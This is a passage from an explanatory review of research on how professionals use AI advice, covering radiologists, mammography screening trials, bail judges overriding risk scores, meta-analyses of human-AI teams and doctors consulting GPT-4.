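The strength of the evidence is how much it should multiply the odds, and b is the weight a person gives it, ideally 1. Suppose half of similar patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and estimates a 70% chance, and the model gives 70% because of the same shadow. The model adds no new information, so the estimate should stay at 70%. If the radiologist treats the model's estimate as independent evidence, the odds become 2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44, or 84%. Even with a weight of only 0.5, half the ideal, the odds become 3.56, or 78%, which is still too high.

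Only 16% of radiologists said afterwards that they thought the model was inaccurate, so distrust is a poor explanation for the low weight they gave it. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Seeing the model's probabilities slowed radiologists by about 4%. No patient's care depended on the answers, so the experiment can't show how liability affects reliance.

Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy would give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone, and few to a radiologist with the model's help. If radiologists correctly combined the model's output with their own information, the best policy would give many more cases to radiologists with the model's help. The radiologists had seen the model's output on only fifty example patients before they started, so longer practice or better training might help.

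### Better results in cancer screening

AI has clearly helped in breast cancer screening, where it usually does more than give a probability. A Swedish trial called MASAI randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each examination.

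*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports a cancer screening trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. With AI, they also had 44% fewer readings to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76 without it), which suggests that radiologists did not miss more dangerous cancers while finding the extra ones. The trial did not test whether fewer women died. It also tested a whole way of working, so it can't show how much of the gain came from radiologists following the AI's advice.

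In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists in Germany. The radiologists first read each mammogram without a warning from the AI. If they judged it normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the area and prompted them to look again.

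Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077, or 48%. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 204 had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, though the second radiologist might have found some of them anyway. The study doesn't show how many of the rejected alerts were right.

After statistical adjustment, the cancer detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and slightly fewer women had to return for further tests with AI. Before adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment matters because radiologists chose when to use the AI and tended to use it on examinations that looked normal. Staff at Vara, which makes the system, took part in the research.

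The system also labelled more than half of all examinations "normal", which could make radiologists look less closely. Among these examinations, radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group, where they did not see the label. The difference rests on only 45 cancers and could easily be due to chance or to which examinations radiologists chose. A small eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes gives more reason for concern. When the AI missed a cancer, the ten breast-screening readers typically caught it in 39% of cases with the AI's help and in 71% without it.

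Experience only partly protects professionals from wrong advice. In another experiment in the review, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers first showed ten correct suggestions to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The results therefore show how strongly people can respond to bad advice, but they don't measure how often this happens in hospitals.

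Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can recheck a marked area in seconds, but checking a probability or a diagnosis may mean repeating much of the original work. This fits the maze experiments described earlier, in which people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking took little effort. Sánchez's explanation remains a hypothesis, because the mammogram and chest X-ray studies differed in many other ways.

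People can use a model for a long time without learning whether it is any good. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, before anyone outside the company that made it had evaluated it. An independent test later found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw one alert at a time and had no easy way to notice the cases it missed. Disclosure rules for clinical tools could help with this problem.

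### Judges who override a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large US city, who decided whether defendants should wait for trial at home or in jail. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested for a new crime. An algorithm scored both risks from facts such as age and criminal record, and recommended release or detention.

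In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, judges overrode the algorithm's recommendation 18% of the time. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The recommendation still influenced judges, as release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where it changed from release to detention.

These overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. A judge who releases fewer people may have fewer problems without being better at predicting them. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

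They could do this because the court assigned cases almost at random, so judges who worked the same shifts saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a given level of risk, so their results show roughly how that whole group would behave. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate (the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again) against the share of defendants that judge released, then extended the line to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this at different risk levels to estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released as many people as each judge.

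By this method, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had released the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points.

| Who chooses which defendants to release | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| Judges | about 16% |
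| Chance | about 15% |
| The algorithm | about 14% |

The algorithm was not a strong predictor either. In the table, which uses the study's averages for a release rate of roughly 80%, it beat chance by only about one point, and each estimate has a standard error of about one point. The fact that most judges did worse than the algorithm is therefore stronger evidence that their overrides were poor than that the algorithm was good.

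The more accurate judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and made similar use of the facts in its score, but they seem to have made better use of other information. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. So the number of overrides is a poor measure of how well a judge uses an algorithm.

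Visible failures also influenced the less accurate judges. After hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, but misconduct rates did not detectably improve. Lack of time may have contributed to poor decisions, though the study did not test this. Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and hearings tended to last less than five minutes.

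The results depend on extending the line correctly and on judges having no other aims. They were similar for different types of misconduct and groups of defendants. But the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good judges reliably, so a court could not simply let the best 10% override the algorithm.

### Who answers for a mistake?

Professionals may follow an algorithm's recommendation because it protects them if they turn out to be wrong, even if they don't think the algorithm is more accurate than they are. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. Albright suggests that this happened because the recommendation reduced judges' liability for mistakes.

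Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They soon returned to their usual behaviour, and misconduct rates barely changed. The judges probably wanted to avoid blame for releasing someone dangerous, since their opinion of the algorithm's accuracy is unlikely to have risen and fallen so quickly.

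Sánchez notes that a doctor could be liable for following a wrong AI recommendation or for ignoring a right one. The body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part, according to a September 2026 opinion article that the review cites. We still have little evidence on how legal risk affects doctors' reliance on AI, because most experiments have no legal consequences.

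### Is the pair better than the better partner?

Whether decisions improve depends on what they are compared with. An employer who must keep a person in charge will want to know whether that person is more accurate with AI than without it. An employer who could let the AI decide alone should also ask whether the person using AI does better than the AI alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. The paper used Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples.

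People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result varied a great deal with the circumstances:

| Circumstances | Pair compared with the better partner (g) |
|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
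| Creating something, such as text or an image | +0.19 (not significantly different from zero) |

One experiment in the collection used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time on both fake hotel reviews and bird photographs. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. On the photographs, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. The chest X-ray and bail results fit this pattern, since the model was better than most of the professionals in both.

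A person and an AI together did not do significantly better or worse when the AI gave explanations or confidence scores. The type of participant also made no significant difference, which is some reassurance that results from online workers apply to professionals. But an average across such different tasks could hide real effects, and there were too few studies to test combinations of factors.

The comparison is also slightly biased against the human-AI pair. Picking the better partner after seeing the results favours whichever had good luck in the experiment, and an employer usually has to choose in advance. This bias matters most when people and AI are about equally good, and it can't explain most of the loss when the AI is much better.

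### Judging separately

If people are poor at deciding when to follow advice, one option is to withhold it. Berger and colleagues propose a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides.

They tested it on their ten datasets by combining answers that people had already given without advice. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points on average. The next table uses their overall averages to show what happens, out of every 100 cases, to those on which the first person and the AI disagree.

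| Disagreement | Cases | Right with advice | Right with a second person | Right if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| AI is wrong | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total | 34 | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

When people who received advice disagreed with the AI, they usually stuck with their first answer, which was a mistake in most cases. A second person, who had no first answer to defend, sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right. But that person rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, much less often than people who received advice.

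By these averages, the tree is about as accurate as letting the AI decide every case. It is therefore most useful where a person has to approve the decision, or where people and AI are similarly accurate and make different mistakes. If two people who are each right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 80% of the time made unrelated mistakes, the tree's accuracy would be:

(0.75 × 0.80) + (0.75 × 0.20 × 0.75) + (0.25 × 0.80 × 0.75) = 86%

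The three terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right, and where only the AI is right. In the last two, the second person has to choose the right answer. Real gains are smaller because people and AI often get the same cases wrong.

Separate judgements may also protect people's skills. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before they began using it, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall, and no other study in the review measured skills in this way.

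### The case for keeping advice

The tree needs more staff than advice, which requires only one person per case. Across the ten datasets, the tree required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. A fairer test would compare the tree with two people who both receive advice. Hospitals that already pay two radiologists to read each mammogram could adopt the tree more easily than a hotline with one worker per call. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior experts for the disagreements, which would make better use of their time.

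Advice also gives people a better chance of catching the AI's mistakes. That could matter more than average accuracy if following a wrong answer does far more harm than rejecting a right one. And the tree did worse than some forms of advice on fake hotel reviews, where people were hardly better than chance, so a second opinion helped little.

A vote also discards the reasons behind each answer. An alert on a mammogram can point to something the radiologist overlooked, and a call worker may know why a risk score is wrong. The German screening system keeps some benefits of both approaches, because radiologists form their own opinion first and see an alert only if the AI strongly disagrees. Advice also suits work without a fixed set of answers, such as drafting a treatment plan, where two people could disagree with the AI and with each other.

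People can improve at using advice, and designers can improve how they present it. For example, people accept imperfect forecasts more readily when they can adjust them. The tree has so far been tested only on answers people gave for other purposes. People might take less care if they knew an AI and a colleague would catch their mistakes.

### Professionals and language models

Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. By October 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI by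 itself.

Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate how much language models help people at work. People and AI also did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Both findings are exploratory because the studies differed in many other ways, and the agents may have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks missed.

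Doctors gained little from GPT-4 in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis that Sánchez found. Fifty doctors worked through up to six written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The trial was small, but its results make a gain of more than about eight points unlikely. It did not measure why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked the model poor questions, stuck to their first diagnosis or rejected good suggestions. Training in how to question a model would help doctors who ask poor questions, but those who reject a correct diagnosis need a better way to judge when the model is right.

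GPT-4 is now several generations old, and doctors who use newer models can lose even more accuracy by rejecting good advice. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and a model on 92%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the model is right 79% of the time. If the model's accuracy rises to 98%, that share rises to 94%. The doctor then needs a strong reason to override the model, such as a symptom that wasn't included in its input.

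People who follow a better model more often also accept more of its remaining mistakes, and training may not prevent this. In another trial in the review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases and could consult a language model when they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the cases. Those doctors reasoned less accurately than the ones who received unaltered advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.
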